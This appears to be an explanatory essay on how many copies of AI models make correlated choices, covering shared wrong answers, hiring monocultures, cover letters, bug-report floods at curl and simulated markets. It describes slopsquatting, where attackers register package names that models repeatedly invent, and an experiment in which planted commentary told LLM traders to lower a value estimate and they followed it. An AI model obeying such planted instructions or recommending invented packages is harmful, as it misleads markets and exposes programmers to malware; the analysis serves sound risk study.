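Let $N$ instances each make a choice that one can write as a number, for example how many shares to sell. Let every choice have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of choices have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average adds up $N$ terms for the instances taken singly and $N(N-1)$ terms for the pairs, and divides by $N^2$:

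$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X)=\frac{N\sigma^2+N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2}=\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N}+\rho\sigma^2$$

The first term on the right shrinks towards zero as the population grows. The second term, the *risk floor*, doesn't contain $N$, so this part of the population's combined error remains however many instances join.

If the instances were independent, the average of $n$ of them would have variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting that equal to the expression above and solving for $n$ gives the *effective number of decision-makers*:

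$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

For a million instances with a correlation of 0.1, this is 1,000,000 divided by 100,000.9, or almost exactly ten. For a large population the answer is close to $1/\rho$, and the number of instances hardly matters:

| Instances | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

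Suppose a million instances each advise a user every morning to sell a share or keep it, and each advises selling half the time. If they decide independently, the number advising selling on a given morning averages 500,000, with a standard deviation of 500. If the correlation between any two instances' choices is 0.1, the average is the same but the standard deviation is about 158,000, as it would be if ten coin tosses each decided the advice given to 100,000 users.

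The effective number describes the size of ordinary swings but can hide extreme ones. Suppose the million instances decide independently on nine mornings out of ten. On the tenth, they all react to one headline in the same way, and are equally likely to all advise selling or all advise keeping. The correlation is again 0.1 and the effective number is again ten. But all the instances advise selling on one morning in 20, while ten people deciding by coin toss would all do so on one morning in 1,024. Assessing the risk of a crash therefore requires knowing when the instances agree as well as how much they agree on average.

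The formula leaves out constant mistakes. If every instance leans too far towards selling by the same small amount every day, the average is wrong by that amount for any $N$, and the correlation can still be zero.

Watching a single instance reveals nothing about the correlation $\rho$. The instance advises selling on half of the mornings whether or not the other 999,999 agree with it, and it can truthfully report that rate if asked. Measuring $\rho$ requires at least two instances advising on the same set of mornings.

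### Different models, the same mistakes

An obvious remedy is to use models from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different such models are. They took the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard run at Stanford, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer.

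On Helm, the average pair of models chose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions that both missed, compared with one third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Some agreement has a simple explanation, such as one model being derived from another. But no explanation is publicly known for why a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed.

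Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models' errors alike. On the Hugging Face data, two models from one company agreed on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often than two from different companies, and a shared base architecture added 7.6 points. On Helm, a shared company added 2.2 points. More accurate models, which people most want to use, also had more similar errors, even after allowing for company and architecture.

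Part of the rise with accuracy could come from the exams themselves. If the answer key to a question is wrong, every good model gives the correct answer and the researchers count this as a shared error. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern outside exams, when 20 models rated how well CVs matched job advertisements. They compared pairs of models by how each model's ratings deviated from a human's, but any mistake by the human rater enters both models' deviations and makes them look more alike.

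The overlap in wrong answers is also large in other exam data. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions, each of which had nine wrong options. On one of those 160, all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six more, 36 of them did. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

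The Colombian study also had 15 models vote. If each model were right 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right on 99.6% of questions. The real vote got 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but this is weak support for the study's inference that the group together "knows" the answer although no vote can recover it. If each question had four options, 15 people guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time, even though their guesses would not show which answer was right.

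### Seven models and 64 scenarios

Unlike exam questions, many of the choices that agents make have no right answer. In their first experiment, Ross and colleagues measured correlation in trading decisions. They gave seven language models 64 scenarios that varied how far a share's price was from its true value, how the price had been moving, how volatile it was, and what analysts thought. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario. For each model, they fitted a line that predicts its trades from the gap between price and value, and kept the differences between the actual and predicted trades. These differences include responses to price trends and analysts' stories, and are not necessarily mistakes.

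Seven models make 21 pairs. Across these pairs, the leftovers were more strongly correlated when the two models were more capable on average. Ross and colleagues measured capability in two ways that have nothing to do with trading:

| Measure of capability | t-statistic | p-value | Share of variation explained (R²) | p-value for sharing a provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena rating, from people's votes between models | 3.94 | 0.001 | 0.475 | 0.39 |
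| MMLU-Pro, a broad exam | 4.88 | below 0.001 | 0.580 | 0.28 |

The last column shows no detectable effect of two models coming from the same company. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying from more providers does not address the main cause of correlated behaviour.

Ross and colleagues also calculated how far averaging could reduce the variance. A single model's leftovers had a variance of 0.021, and the average over an unlimited number of such models could not fall below 0.010. Dividing 0.010 by 0.021 gives a correlation of about 0.48, so averaging any number of these models would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones. When they drew random groups of two to eight models, the variance followed the formula closely, but the groups came from the same seven models, so this doesn't show whether the formula holds for a wider range of models.

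This panel is too small to support the claim about providers. Ross and colleagues list eight models in an appendix, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, although the experiment used seven. If the seven come from that list, only three of the 21 pairs share a provider, whichever model is missing. With so few, even a sizeable effect could easily go undetected. Kim and colleagues did find a company effect among 349 models on one leaderboard, so the better reading is that using different providers helps a little.

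The capability finding is more solid because Kim and colleagues found the same thing with a different method. But the p-values are too low, since the 21 pairs are not independent observations. Every model appears in six of them, so one unusual model can change the slope of the fitted line. Some models also rank differently on the two measures of capability. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano has the second-lowest exam score on the list and the third-highest Arena rating.

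Averaging five answers also raises the correlation, because it removes much of the random sampling variation between instances. Two single instances would probably agree less than 0.48 suggests. A higher correlation does not necessarily mean a higher floor, $\rho\sigma^2$, because, as Ross and colleagues point out, better reasoning may shrink $\sigma^2$ while $\rho$ grows. They report one floor for the whole panel, so the experiment doesn't show which effect is larger. They then used simulated markets to study how correlated agents affect prices.

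### Package names that nobody had registered

Programmers usually rely on ready-made *packages* from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, where anyone with an e-mail address can publish one. Language models that write code sometimes tell the programmer to install a package that does not exist. If nobody has published a package under that name, the installation fails, which is only a nuisance. But if a model keeps inventing the same name, an attacker who notices can publish malicious code under it for programmers to install. Security researchers call this *slopsquatting*.

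Publishing malware under a package name that models invent is only worthwhile if the name recurs, and many do. Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem* reports on university research that ran 16 models on 576,000 coding tasks and found that 19.7% of the packages they recommended did not exist. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten attempts and 39% never came back. An attacker can find the recurring names by asking models typical questions and noting which invented names return, without seeing anyone's conversations.

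People do install packages whose names models have invented. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports that Bar Lanyado published a harmless package in January 2024 under a name that models had repeatedly invented, and that it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Root.cz adds that Alibaba had copied the invented command into the documentation of one of its projects. Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026) describes another name, react-codeshift, which a model apparently made by blending two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Copies of instructions mentioning it reached 237 GitHub projects before a researcher registered the name to keep attackers from using it, and downloads followed.

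Those figures partly concern older models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the university team's prompts on five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and checked every suspicious name against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist. This is about the same rate as the best commercial models of 2024, and far below the 21.7% average for that year's open models.

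Together, the five models invented 2,282 different names, but all five invented only 104 of them. Churilov found that two models shared, on average, 22% of the names that either had invented. The highest overlap was 34%, between a DeepSeek model and an OpenAI model. Two Anthropic models shared only 18%, one of the lowest figures. This is only one pair of models, but it fits the finding of Ross and colleagues that a common provider matters little.

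Churilov suggests two reasons why rival companies' models produce the same false package name. Tutorials often call a package by an informal name, and every company trains on the same tutorials. Models also apply naming conventions to packages that don't follow them. Both causes remain after one company corrects its own model.

Attackers have taken up the idea, but not yet on a large scale. Root.cz describes PhantomRaven, a campaign exposed in autumn 2025, as one of the first large ones in which researchers recognised the pattern. Churilov found that 25 of the 2,282 names were registered within about six months. One of these packages carried malware, and researchers or defenders may have registered many of the others. His list of shared names was accidentally public during that time, and the names on it were no more likely to be registered than the rest. But at least 23 other packages that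 the models recommended had previously hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

An instance with access to the registry can look up a name, which catches the mistake if no attacker has registered it yet. Once an attacker has, the same check confirms that the package exists, though its age and publisher might still reveal the attack. The instance cannot learn from its own conversation that thousands of other programmers have been given the same name, which is why the attacker registered it.

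### The older argument about identical software

Computer-security specialists have long worried about *monoculture*, in which many machines run the same program and therefore have the same weak points. The Morris worm worked only on certain versions of the Unix operating system, so it infected a couple of thousand of the fifty thousand machines on the early internet. Clifford Stoll argued in 1989 that it would have disabled all of them if they had all run the vulnerable version.

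Much of this also applies to copies of a model. Fifty thousand machines that share a fatal flaw have a correlation of 1, so their effective number is one. But the traditional remedy of running different vendors' products works less well for language models. Two companies that write their operating systems separately will mostly make different mistakes, unless they build in the same component. Companies that train language models use much the same text, and the 104 shared package names came from four companies' models.

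The other difference is how the weakness can be found. A flaw in an operating system is present in every copy, so an expert who studies one machine closely enough can find it and write a correction for the rest. An expert could not find the weakness in the password that Claude Opus 4.6 gave 18 times by studying that password alone. Irregular found it by holding 50 conversations, and an attacker can do the same.

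## Hiring, review and reporting systems that many instances act on

When many model instances judge people, or write to people who must judge something, their combined effect can do harm even if each instance does its job well. This harm doesn't require an attacker, whereas a repeated password does no harm until an attacker notices the repetition.

Suppose the same people apply to ten employers, and each employer rejects 30% of them. If the employers decide independently, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all ten is $0.3^{10}$, or about 6 in a million. If all ten use one screener with the same criteria, they reject the same people, so 30% of applicants are rejected by all ten. No single employer can see the difference, because it rejects 30% either way. The average number of rejections per applicant is also three in both cases.

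Even a small correlation between employers' decisions can greatly increase the number of applicants rejected everywhere, much as a small correlation between people's errors limits how accurate a crowd's average can be. Suppose ten employers each reject 30% of applicants, any two employers' decisions have a correlation of 0.1, and the chance of rejection follows a beta distribution across applicants. Then all ten employers reject about 900 applicants in a million, 150 times as many as if their decisions were independent.

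### The same people every time

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this effect *outcome homogenization*. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share that chance alone would produce:

$$H=\frac{\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ decision-makers fail the person})}{\prod_{i=1}^{k}\Pr(\text{decision-maker } i \text{ fails the person})}$$

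A value of 1 means no more overlap than chance. For the ten employers with one screener, $H$ is about 50,000.

They suspected that systems with shared components would fail the same people, and first tested this with shared training data. Using US census records, they trained three models to predict whether a person had a job, an income above a certain level, and health insurance. They trained the models either on the same people's records or on separate samples of the same size. Sharing records generally raised $H$, both here and on two other datasets. Error rates were nearly identical, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the difference. The overlap was also larger for individuals than for racial groups, where $H$ stayed close to 1, so an audit that only compares groups could miss people whom every model fails.

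The results for shared models were less clear. Bommasani and colleagues found that, on photographs of celebrities, classifiers trained from scratch failed the same people more often than classifiers built on one large pretrained model. They guess that the large model's broad training kept the classifiers built on it from picking up quirks of a small dataset.

The best evidence from real employers concerns pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for 156 employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4.2 million of its applications from 2018 to 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and planning, and a classifier, not a language model, compared their play with that of at least 50 people already in the role. The 1,746 positions shared 555 classifiers, and 42 classifiers served more than one company.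 On average, the software did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers count these as rejections because employers received about 2,400 applications per position and were unlikely to look at the ones it did not recommend.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the figure would be about 3%. The paper's headline figure is that 4% of those who applied to ten positions were rejected from all ten, but only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so this is about 21 people. The figure for four positions is much more reliable because it covers more than 35,000 applicants.

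The excess of applicants rejected everywhere could come from the shared vendor, or from weak applicants doing badly wherever they apply. Bommasani and colleagues compared it with an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. There, the share of "applicants" rejected everywhere matched what independent decisions would produce, so Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess may be peculiar to centralised screening. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and colleagues had made the applications equally appealing, so even employers with identical standards would have had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ, so unconnected recruiters would also reject some of the same people, and the pymetrics data contain no measure of applicants' quality that could separate the two causes.

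The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, and each applicant passed at least 52. But people apply to only some jobs. When the researchers drew jobs at random from those that overlapping groups of applicants had tried, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of failing all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

The evidence for language models comes from simulations. Kim and colleagues had simulated firms rank the same applicants for the same job and interview the top quarter. If the firms choose applicants at random, the share who get no interview falls quickly, to 0.3% with twenty firms. If all the firms use one model, it stays at 75%. The share was far lower than that when each firm picked a model at random, and only slightly higher than with random picks when the firms all used one company's models or all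 used the newest ones.

*Monocultural Biases* (2026) tested models from ten companies on multiple-choice hiring questions. Models that had gone through post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, were better than raw models at selecting applicants on their qualifications. The share of applicants rejected by every model was also higher after post-training, at 17.3% compared with 5.6% for the raw models. Some of that increase may come from models correctly rejecting the same weak applicants.

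An honest screening instance could report its verdict on an applicant, its reasons, and that it would probably reach the same verdict for any similar job. When every employer uses the same model, this is most of what an overseer needs. But the instance has no information about who the other employers are or where else the person has applied, so it cannot report that all of them rejected the same person. Somebody can find that out by comparing the ten employers' verdicts. Bommasani and colleagues could do so because pymetrics kept one identifier for each applicant across all its clients.

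### When the better screener hires worse people

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that firms sharing a screening algorithm can hire worse people overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the methods they would otherwise use.

A stripped-down version of their model, with invented numbers, shows why. Two firms each want to hire one of three candidates. One candidate is outstanding and is worth 100 to the firm that hires her, and the others are worth nothing. Each firm has its own recruiter, who puts her at the top of the list half the time and at the bottom otherwise. The firms can also buy an algorithm that puts her at the top 70% of the time and at the bottom otherwise, but it gives both of them the same list. They hire in random order, and each takes the highest remaining name on its list. The table gives the average value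 that each firm gets:

| | Firm 2 uses its recruiter | Firm 2 uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 uses its recruiter | 37.5 each, total 75 | Firm 1 gets 32.5, Firm 2 gets 52.5, total 85 |
| Firm 1 uses the algorithm | Firm 1 gets 52.5, Firm 2 gets 32.5, total 85 | 35 each, total 70 |

If each firm uses its own recruiter, both overlook the candidate only when both recruiters make a mistake, which happens 25% of the time. If both use the same algorithm, they overlook her whenever its list is wrong, which happens 30% of the time. Each firm still does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. Its payoff is 52.5 rather than 37.5 if the other firm uses a recruiter, and 35 rather than 32.5 if the other firm uses the algorithm. So both firms buy the algorithm, and each ends up with 35 instead of the 37.5 it would have had if neither had bought it.

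Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that two competing firms will both rationally choose, although they would hire better candidates if both used human evaluators. The proof needs two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on either list must be better on average than the second name on the same list. A firm must also do better when its rival chooses from a less accurate list.

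These conditions do not always hold, and the losses in the worked cases are small. With three candidates of random quality, the shared algorithm leaves the firms about 4% worse off. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under one common model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. Under another, with 15 candidates, a firm does better using the same list as its rival than using an independent list of equal accuracy. But if some workers cost more than they produce, the shared algorithm's outcome can have negative value even when the best outcome has positive value.

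An honest instance of the algorithm could report that it ranks better than the firm's recruiter, and this would be true in every cell of the table. The firms' pooled records would show that they hired the best candidate 70% of the time, but not that two recruiters would have managed 75%, because no firm tried that. The loss does not appear in any single instance, and finding it requires comparing these firms with firms that hire in some other way.

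### One good screener or many poor ones

A shared screener could plausibly wrong fewer people than human recruiters, who are inconsistent and often biased, even if it always wrongs the same people. The invented example partly supports this, since two firms using the algorithm do better than two recruiters once the algorithm finds the best candidate more than 75% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the total loss in a hiring market where firms follow shared advice. It concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets, but leaves other models open.

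*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that people excluded by a shared screener could reasonably reject it if some affordable alternative reduced exclusion, but that their complaint is much weaker if the alternative would only exclude other people instead. With ten vacancies and a hundred applicants, ninety people go without a job under any method. Employers can also all be right to reject the same applicant, such as a lawyer who has not passed the bar exam.

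But people who apply more than once benefit when recruiters make different mistakes, because a good applicant whom one recruiter overlooks has a fresh chance with the next. The *Critics* paper retells the story of Kyle Behm, who was repeatedly rejected and eventually learned that every firm had used the same hiring algorithm, which had seemingly picked up on his mental health condition and marked him down for it. Human prejudice varies more between firms. The 2022 paper by Bommasani and colleagues cites a finding that 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant could escape much of it by applying elsewhere.

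One screener is easier to check and correct than thousands of recruiters, but checking only its overall results can miss disparities in individual positions. The screening vendor pymetrics tried to remove bias from each of its models, and across all positions combined, Black applicants passed at 90% of the rate of white applicants, above the 80% threshold below which US regulators look for discrimination. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions fell below 80% for Black applicants, and those positions received a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

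The defence is a good reason for a firm to use an accurate algorithm, but a poor reason for every firm to use the same one. The highest total in the table, 85, comes from one firm using the algorithm and the other using a recruiter. That mixture beats two copies of the algorithm at any hit rate below 100%, but neither firm wants to be the one with the recruiter. How much this matters in real hiring is unknown, because it depends on whether the people every firm rejects would have been good at the job.

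### Cover letters that lost their meaning

Many other instances write cover letters for applicants. Economists since Spence (1973) have argued that an act that takes effort or money can reveal something hidden about the person who does it. Tailoring a letter takes effort, and if able workers find this easier, employers can learn about ability from the letter even when the job involves no letter-writing.

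Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this using internal records provided by Freelancer.com, a website where people hire freelancers for small jobs. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications that 212,000 workers sent. Galdin and Silbert split the data at the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The website added its own letter-writing tool in April 2023, and its records show who used the tool, though employers could not see who had.

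To measure how well a letter fitted a job, the researchers had a language model answer nine questions about it with 0, 1 or 2. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details of the post, and counted double. The other four covered general qualities such as clear English. Letters copied almost unchanged from a worker's earlier application got zero for tailoring. Scores ranged from 0 to 18. The researchers measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job and the application, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

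To see how much employers cared, they estimated how far a worker would have to cut their price to gain as much as from a letter one standard deviation better:

| | Before ChatGPT | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Average letter score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut equal to a better letter | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Price cut equal to a better reputation on the site | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |

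The first three "afterwards" figures come from the last four months of the data, when the market had had time to adjust. Letter scores varied more than before, but employers could no longer learn much from the differences. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application wrote better letters, and hired workers with better letters were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Letters from the website's tool averaged 11.9, and the better ones came from workers who had spent less time on the application. Effort still predicted a five-star rating, but letter quality no longer did.

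These figures do not show who lost work as a result, so Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT. In their model, workers choose a price and an effort level, and employers infer ability from the letters. They then simulated the same market without letters. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth of ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they could not win jobs by cutting their prices. Average wages fell by 5%, while the total value of the market fell by 1%.

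The simulation removes letters entirely, but employers in the real data still gave them some weight, so the true change was probably smaller. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), another study of the same website, also found that letters lost value and that employers relied more on workers' past jobs on the site. It found no evidence of a change in overall matching rates or wages over six months. This conflicts with the simulated fall in wages, but not necessarily with the change in who gets hired, since a market can fill the same number of jobs with different people. Reputation also became more valuable in Galdin and Silbert's own figures, which is consistent with employers relying more on past jobs. Past work is a good substitute for letters for workers who have some, but most of the workers had never won a job on the site.

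An instance that writes a letter could truthfully tell the worker that it fits the job and reads better than what most people write in two minutes. It might add, from its training, that employers now discount polished letters. It could not report how much employers on this website discount them this month. The website's hiring records show this, but the letters written by other instances would not, because they don't record employers' loss of trust. Workers who write their own letters suffer from the same distrust, so comparing users with non-users inside one market would understate the harm. Only experiments that vary AI use across whole markets can detect the full harm.

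### More than one report a day

Employers on Freelancer.com seriously considered about 12 applications per job before ChatGPT's release and 17 afterwards, while the number they received more than doubled. Employers can ignore the other applications, but people who receive reports of security flaws have to read them all, because any one may be real.

From April 2019, curl, a free tool for transferring data, paid rewards for reports of security flaws. During 2025 the project received more and more worthless reports produced with AI. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* describes seven submissions within sixteen hours, and twenty in the first weeks of 2026. According to LWN, a news site, curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, added a form that asked whether the reporter had used AI, and people admitted it for three or four reports and then stopped. He banned reporters, but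 they could open a new account the next day, and public shaming worked only partly. In a post that LWN quoted, he wrote that handling the reports took "a serious mental toll". He ended the rewards on 1 February 2026.

Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that worthless reports have not been a problem since March, but that good ones were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. By late May the rate was four to five times that of 2024, more than one report a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. In the same post, Stenberg said his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time.

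In his weekly e-mail *Daniel's week* of 11 April 2026, Stenberg wrote that seven reports had come in and one had turned out to be a real vulnerability. Most of the reports were well made, but many described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. On 5 June he reported thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, already more than for any earlier release, and on 12 June he reported eighteen. These figures come from one maintainer, but he is counting his own queue.

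In the first phase, some instances may have been able to tell their users that a finding was weak or that they had not checked it. Better elicitation might have stopped some of those reports, though not the ones from people who only wanted the money. In LWN's account of his talk, Stenberg says the problem is really humans, for whom AI makes submitting a report easy. In the second phase, an instance that reported a real flaw in curl was already being honest, and curl's users are safer for it. Eighteen such reports in one release cycle still strain the few people who have to confirm and fix them. If a team can handle five reports a week and seven arrive, the backlog grows by about a hundred in a year, and each new report delays all the later ones.

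An agent with web access could have found out about this queue, since Stenberg writes about it in public. At the warehouse, a count of bookings would have been enough to decide what to do. At curl, a count of reports is not enough, because holding back a real vulnerability leaves users exposed. Agents could still sort their findings before sending them. Six of the seven reports in that April week did not need to go into the security queue, and an instance that judged the severity of its own finding correctly could have known whether it belonged there without knowing about the other six.

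## Financial markets in which many agents trade alike

Unlike the reports that piled up at curl, orders in a financial market can cause one another, because each sale lowers the price that the other agents see, and many of them have instructions to sell when the price falls.

### Three rounds of selling

After testing how alike seven models trade, Ross and colleagues built a simulated market with a very simple price rule. The new price is the old price plus an impact factor multiplied by the net orders per agent:

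$$P_t = P_{t-1} + \delta\,\frac{\text{net}_t}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents, and $\text{net}_t$ is the number of shares they buy in round $t$ minus the number they sell. The impact factor $\delta$ is how far the price moves if every agent buys or sells one share. It is smaller when more other people are ready to trade.

Suppose 1,000 agents trade a share that costs 100 dollars, and the impact factor is 5 dollars. A worrying headline appears, and 600 agents sell one share each. That is 0.6 shares per agent, so the price falls by 3 dollars. Many agents also follow a risk rule to protect their clients, selling once losses reach a limit. Suppose that for every dollar the price fell in the previous round, 100 agents reach their limit and sell one share each.

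| Round | Why agents sell | Shares sold | Price change | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The headline | 600 | −3.00 | 97.00 |
| 2 | The fall of 3.00 | 300 | −1.50 | 95.50 |
| 3 | The fall of 1.50 | 150 | −0.75 | 94.75 |

Each later round lowers the price by less, and it settles at 94 dollars. The headline caused half of the drop and the risk rules caused the other half.

In this example, each dollar of decline triggers sales that take off another 50 cents. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, a study of AI wealth advisers, calls this ratio the loop gain, $\kappa$, and gives the general result for a market where the price moves in proportion to orders:

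$$\text{total fall}=\frac{\text{first fall}}{1-\kappa}$$

With a gain of 0.5, a first fall of 3 dollars grows to a total of 6 dollars. If 160 agents sold for each dollar the price fell, the gain would be 0.8 and the total fall 15 dollars. With 200 agents, the gain would be 1 and each round of selling would be as large as the last. The price would then keep falling until the agents ran out of shares, new buyers entered the market or the exchange stopped trading.

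The size of the first fall depends on how alike the agents are. If each agent tossed a coin to decide whether to buy or sell one share, their orders would mostly cancel and the price would typically move by about 16 cents. If any two agents' choices had a correlation of 0.1, the price would typically move by about $1.60.

These agents can observe more than the ones that booked lorries, because the price is public and reflects what everyone has done. But a fall of 1.50 dollars looks the same whether it comes from worse news or from other agents' risk rules. An agent that sells in the third round can honestly report that the price fell and its client's limit required a sale. An overseer who collected such reports from all the agents would learn that 450 of the 1,050 sales were triggered by the price alone, which no single agent knew. The overseer still wouldn't know the impact factor, which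 depends on how many outsiders are willing to buy.

### Selling by formula before AI agents

Markets had this problem before language models. According to Kohli, in October 1987 institutions managed $60 billion to $90 billion of shares under *portfolio insurance*, a formula that limits a fund's losses by selling as prices fall. When the market dropped that month, a handful of institutions accounted for a large share of the selling. Each fund could have described its own formula exactly, but how far prices would drop depended on how many other funds used a similar one.

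In August 2007, funds that picked shares by computer and held similar positions cut them at the same time. Ross and colleagues point to the Flash Crash of 2010, which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value, as a case of trading algorithms with similar rules acting together. Formula-based selling is still common. Kohli cites an estimate of up to $2 trillion in strategies that adjust their holdings to volatility (the size of recent price swings) and sell when it rises.

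### Better prices, until every trader reads the same comments

Ross and colleagues used their price rule to test whether language-model traders make a market more or less stable. Their market has one stock and runs for 100 rounds. The stock's true value started at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the rounds, and fell to 90 after two thirds. The language-model traders were copies of one model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, and they traded alongside *noise traders*, which buy and sell at random. Each language-model trader saw the price, its recent history, its own cash and shares, and a rough estimate of the true value.

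The measure of success was the *tracking error*, the average distance between the price and the true value. It fell steadily as language models replaced noise traders, for all three models. When all the traders were language models, the error depended on how strongly they reacted to a gap between price and value:

| Model | Extra shares ordered per unit of gap | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
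| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores highest of the three on general ability but traded most cautiously, so it left the largest error.

The result shows that copies acting alike can help a market when they are right. But the noise traders are a weak baseline, because they know nothing about the true value, while the language models receive an estimate of it. A short program that bought below the estimate and sold above it would presumably have beaten the noise traders too.

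In the next experiment, every trader also read eight pieces of market commentary in each round. In one version, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, and the language models still tracked the true value better than noise traders did. In the other, all eight comments claimed that the estimate of the true value was 25–30% too high and told the traders to use a lower figure. The tracking error then rose with the share of language models. With no noise traders, it reached five to seven times the error of a market of only noise traders.

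The traders' main strength was trading on the share's value, and the commentary made this work against them. When the true value rises to 120 and the price is still near 100, a trader should buy. But a trader who believes that 120 is 25–30% too high will value the share at about 92 to 96, and sell. Every order moved the price towards the true value when the comments were mixed, but when they were unanimous, 68% of Gemini's orders did, 54% of Haiku's and only 42% of Sonnet's.

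This experiment is harsher than an ordinary wave of bad news because the comments included instructions. A trader that obeyed them may have been following instructions rather than reasoning badly, and more capable models may follow instructions better. Ross and colleagues ran each condition only three times. Still, the experiment supports their earlier point about shared circumstances, since models from several companies would not have helped if they had all read and believed the same eight comments.

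Honest reporting would have helped here, because any one trader could have reported that it was selling because eight comments said the estimate was too high. That would have been its real reason, even though it was wrong about the share. Every trader had read the same text, so an overseer who knew that the comments were false could have traced the error from that single report.

### Risk rules that sell at the same time

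Kohli's study, dated 30 October 2026, simulates a later stage in which AI agents manage savings for many clients. Each agent forms a view of the market, adjusts the client's portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades. The simulated market contains 20 large US companies, and its price movements come from 33 years of their real daily returns. The model is the work of one independent researcher, who calibrated it to outside data where available. Its agents follow fixed rules instead of running on language models.

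Kohli first calculates how many independent decision-makers the agents amount to. For a very large number of clients, the effective number is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{(1-h)\,\left[c+(1-c)H\right]}$$

where $h$ is the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from each client's own circumstances, and $c$ is the share of the remaining variation that is common to all companies' models. $H$ is the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same company's model. In September 2026, one company had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use, which gives $H = 0.66$. With $c = 0.48$ and $h = 0.4$, the result is 2.0, however many millions of clients the agents serve. If every client used a different company's model, the number would rise only to 3.5.

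The figure of 2.0 is sensitive to its inputs. The value of 0.48, which Kohli takes from the correlation experiment of Ross and colleagues, probably overstates how alike single instances are. Kohli cites no measurement for $h$ and varies it from 0.2 to 0.9 in other runs. At those values, the same formula gives 1.5 and 12.

In Kohli's simulations, the similarity of the agents' views had little effect on market-wide selling, even though the agents amounted to only two effective investors. The main measure is how far the agents' own trades pushed the whole market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. This drop was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. It did not grow when more of the agents used the same company's model, and if anything it shrank slightly.

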